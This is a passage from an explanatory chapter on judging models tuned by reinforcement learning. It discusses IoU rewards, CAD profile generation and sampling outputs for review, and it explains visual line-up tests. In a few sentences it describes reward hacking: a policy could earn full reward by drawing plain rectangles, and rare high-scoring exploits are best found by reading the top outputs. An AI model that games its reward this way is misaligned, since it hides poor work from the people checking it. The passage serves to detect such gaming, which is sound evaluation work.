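Verma trained the model with a reward for an exactly correct count. Free-running accuracy rose from about 78% to 100% in around 127 steps, which took about an hour. Verma concludes that the training closed the gap between teacher-forced and free-running accuracy, but doesn't report the teacher-forced accuracy in the chapter, so the size of that gap is unknown. If the model answered with only a single number, its input would be the same in both tests and there would be no gap.

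The run clearly succeeded by the measure that matters to a user. It is weaker evidence for the warning, because a model that already counts correctly 78% of the time was not failing at the task. The warning still applies to any table that puts predicted words beside a reference.

### Overlap between boxes

A picture allows partial matches that are harder to misread than matching words. In Verma's next task, RefCOCO, the model reads a phrase such as "the red cup on the left" and draws a box around the object. The reward is the *intersection over union* (IoU), the area that the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover:

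$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{\text{area of overlap}}{\text{area of union}}$$

If the true box is 4 units wide and 2 high, and the model draws the same box one unit too far to the right, the overlap is 6 and the union is 10, so the IoU is 0.6. In Verma's run the average rose from 0.321 to a peak of 0.881 at step 44, then fell to 0.790 by step 84.

Verma argues that IoU is hard to exploit because the only way to increase the overlap is to locate the object better. Hedging, at least, doesn't help. In forecasting, predicting the average of two possible outcomes can halve the expected squared error compared with guessing one of them. With IoU, if the phrase could refer to either of two touching cups of equal size, a box around both scores 0.5 whichever is meant, and a box around one picked at random also scores 0.5 on average.

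A score of 0.5 could come from a box around two cups or from a loose box around the right cup. Drawing the boxes on the picture shows which of these happened.

### Drawings made with ruler and compass

Matching tokens and matching shapes can differ much more in drawings with many parts. If a reference rectangle's corners are listed in order around the outline as A, B, C, D, a model that lists B, C, D, A draws the same rectangle, although no corner matches by position. A model that lists A, B, D, C gets two of the four positions right but draws a bow tie, with two sides crossing and the same bounding box as the rectangle.

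In *Draw It Like Euclid*, Li, Lambourne and colleagues (2026) at the software company Autodesk trained a transformer to draw outlines of this kind for computer-aided design (CAD). The outlines, called *profiles*, are closed shapes made of lines, arcs and circles, which designers extend into solid parts. The team extracted 318,208 profiles from existing CAD models and held back 2% for testing. They always start a profile near its bottom left corner to avoid the ambiguity of the shifted rectangle.

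Each sequence begins with a geometric prompt that gives properties such as the area, the outer size, the positions of holes and some of the lines. The model then writes construction steps, for example "find where these two lines cross", and finally the profile itself. The steps work like a chain of thought. Adding them to supervised training raised the share of outputs written in valid code from 88.1% to 94.0%.

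The team then tuned this model by policy gradient. The reward favoured profiles with no crossing edges and no edges below a minimum length, and it penalised output that the program could not read. It did not compare the output with the true profile or check it against the prompt. They tried GRPO and two algorithms that differ from it mainly in the baseline. ReMax uses the reward of the output produced by always taking the most probable token, and RLOO uses the average reward of the other completions in the group.

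| Measure | Before tuning | ReMax | GRPO | RLOO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid code | 94.0% | 94.5% | 97.5% | 97.6% |
| No crossing edges | 84.0% | 85.3% | 90.3% | 90.5% |
| No short edges | 94.3% | 94.8% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| Error in area | 0.238 | 0.210 | 0.170 | 0.162 |
| Symmetry (IoU with mirror image) | 0.859 | 0.865 | 0.886 | 0.886 |
| Outer size (IoU of bounding boxes) | 0.984 | 0.981 | 0.985 | 0.983 |
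| Requested lines present | 0.983 | 0.981 | 0.978 | 0.976 |
| Distance of holes from request | 0.0318 | 0.0153 | 0.0232 | 0.0402 |
| Error in share of smooth corners | 0.0786 | 0.0799 | 0.0814 | 0.0816 |

The three rewarded properties improved under every algorithm, as did area and symmetry, which were not part of the reward. The table shows that the outer size barely changed and that RLOO placed holes less accurately than the untuned model, although Li and colleagues describe consistent gains across a broad set of measures that includes both. All three algorithms slightly reduced the share of requested lines and increased the error in smooth corners.

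Part of the improvement in crossing edges may come from more outputs being readable. If the percentages are shares of all outputs, 89.4% of the readable profiles had no crossing edges before tuning and 92.6% after GRPO. With no change in that share, the rise in valid code alone would have lifted the overall figure from 84.0% to 87.1%, about half the gain. (The short-edge figures are slightly higher than those for valid code, so the paper may not have used the same denominator throughout.)

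A plain rectangle passes all three validity checks regardless of the prompt, so a policy could earn the full reward by drawing simpler shapes. The better scores for area and symmetry suggest that this didn't happen on a large scale. The most direct check would be the number of edges, since a shape with fewer edges is less likely to cross itself. The prompt specifies that number, but the paper's main comparison leaves it out.

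### What a rendering shows

Faults such as a missing hole or a crossed edge are easier to see in a drawing of a profile than in a list of coordinates. A drawing can also reveal problems that nobody thought to measure. When Li and colleagues asked for a small area, the model drew a shape with a thin region, which disappeared when they asked for a larger area. A shape with such a thin region can pass every validity check and match the prompt but may still be too weak to use.

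Another of their pictures shows an error partly caused by the prompt. The prompt specified lines that were symmetric only from left to right but also asked for symmetry from top to bottom, so the model could not satisfy both requests. A symmetry score counts this as a failure of the model, but readers can see the contradiction in the picture.

The validity checks remain necessary because some faults are too small to see. The model places points on a 127 by 127 grid, and the minimum edge length is one grid step. In a thumbnail 100 pixels wide, an edge of that length is less than a pixel long.

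The paper's visual comparison puts each model's drawing beside the geometric prompt rather than the true profile, which is reasonable because many shapes can satisfy the same prompt. Suppose a prompt fixes the outer size, the area and one hole, and the true part has a notch on the left. A drawing with the notch on the right looks wrong beside the true profile but satisfies the prompt. The true profile is more useful for noticing features that aren't in the prompt, such as the even wall thickness of real parts, so it is better to show the drawing, prompt and true profile together when possible.

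### Choosing which samples to read

Hand-picked samples can mislead, just as hand-picked forecast plots can, and samples described as random may still be partly hand-picked. Captions in Ziegler and colleagues' paper describe the outputs as random but add that the examples come from longer tables in the appendix, so the team chose which prompts to show. Readers can check that choice against the longer tables, which the team also printed.

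As with forecast windows, it is better to draw the prompts at random from held-out data before training and keep them the same for every checkpoint. A policy that samples its words gives different answers to the same prompt, so each prompt needs several outputs.

The generation settings also have to stay the same and match the way people will use the model. Verma trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and its accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 10.0% to 26.7% with reasoning mode off. With reasoning mode on, accuracy fell from 45.8% to 22.2%, a drop that an operator would have missed by reading only the answers generated without reasoning.

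Twenty random outputs have an 88% chance of including at least one with a fault that affects 10% of outputs, but only an 18% chance if the fault affects 1%. Reward hacking starts out rare, so it helps to read some of the highest-scoring outputs too. If 2% of outputs exploit the reward and all of them score in the top 5%, twenty random outputs would contain 0.4 exploits on average, while twenty from the top 5% would contain eight. The operator should keep the high-scoring samples in a separate table, because they can't be used to estimate how common the exploit is across all outputs.

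A blind comparison of two checkpoints needs more than five pairs of outputs. With 40 pairs, a reader would prefer the later checkpoint in 27 or more only about 2% of the time if the two were equally good, so that result would suggest the later one is better.

Recording every completion, as Verma advises, helps here too, because an operator who finds a fault late in a run will want to know when it began. A run of 1,000 steps with 256 completions each, at 2 kilobytes per completion, needs only about half a gigabyte. TRL can save logged completions to an online repository, but Hugging Face warns that the repository is public unless the user or organisation has set it to private.

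### Hiding the true sequence in a line-up

A reader who knows which sequence is the reference will find differences whether or not they matter. In *Statistical Inference for Exploratory Data Analysis and Model Diagnostics*, Buja, Cook and colleagues (2009) proposed a test that hides the plot of the real data among plots of simulated data, like a suspect in a police line-up. The program documented in R Documentation's *The line-up protocol* arranges such tests, using 20 plots by default and putting the real one in a random position.

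*Bringing Visual Inference to the Classroom* (2020) matches each step of visual inference to a step in an ordinary hypothesis test. The experimenter states the competing claims, chooses a kind of plot that would show the difference between them, and then generates the comparison plots assuming that one claim, the null hypothesis, is true. The viewer's choice among the plots replaces a calculation. To check a model, Buja and colleagues simulate the comparison datasets from that model.

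The same method suits a trained policy. The operator takes a prompt, generates 19 outputs and hides the true sequence among them. The null hypothesis is that the true sequence could have come from the policy. If it is correct, a viewer who looks for the odd one out will pick the true sequence with probability 1/20, or 5%. With ten independent viewers, the probability of three or more correct picks is

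$$1-\sum_{k=0}^{2}\binom{10}{k}0.05^k\,0.95^{10-k}\approx0.012$$

Three correct picks are therefore good evidence that the policy's outputs differ visibly from real ones, but two are not, because two or more happen by chance 8.6% of the time.

The calculation requires each viewer to see a different line-up. If all ten see the same one, their choices are not independent even if they never speak to each other, because an output that looks odd to one will probably look odd to the rest. Suppose three of the 20 sequences look strange and attract at least three votes each. Under the null hypothesis, the true sequence is as likely as any other to be among those three, so the probability that it gets at least three votes is 3/20, or 15%. This is the maximum, because ten votes can give at most three sequences three votes each, and it is 13 times the probability for independent viewers.

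A policy passes the test when viewers can't find the true sequence, but this may only mean that the test was too weak. If each viewer had a 15% chance of picking the true sequence, three times the chance level, ten viewers would still make fewer than three correct picks between them 82% of the time. Viewers can also miss differences that a specialist would see or that another kind of plot would show. For example, they couldn't see the short edges of CAD profiles in a line-up of thumbnails.

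Passing also doesn't show that the outputs are correct. The false sentence "The meeting was moved to Thursday" looks as natural as the true one to someone who doesn't know when the meeting is. A policy that writes fluent summaries full of false claims could pass easily, and so could one that recites passages from its training data.

A policy can also fail the test while producing good outputs. If it has converged on one phrasing, the 19 generated sentences will be nearly identical and the true one will stand out, even when all 20 are right. Viewers may recognise a human summary by its spelling mistakes, or because it is worse than the generated ones.
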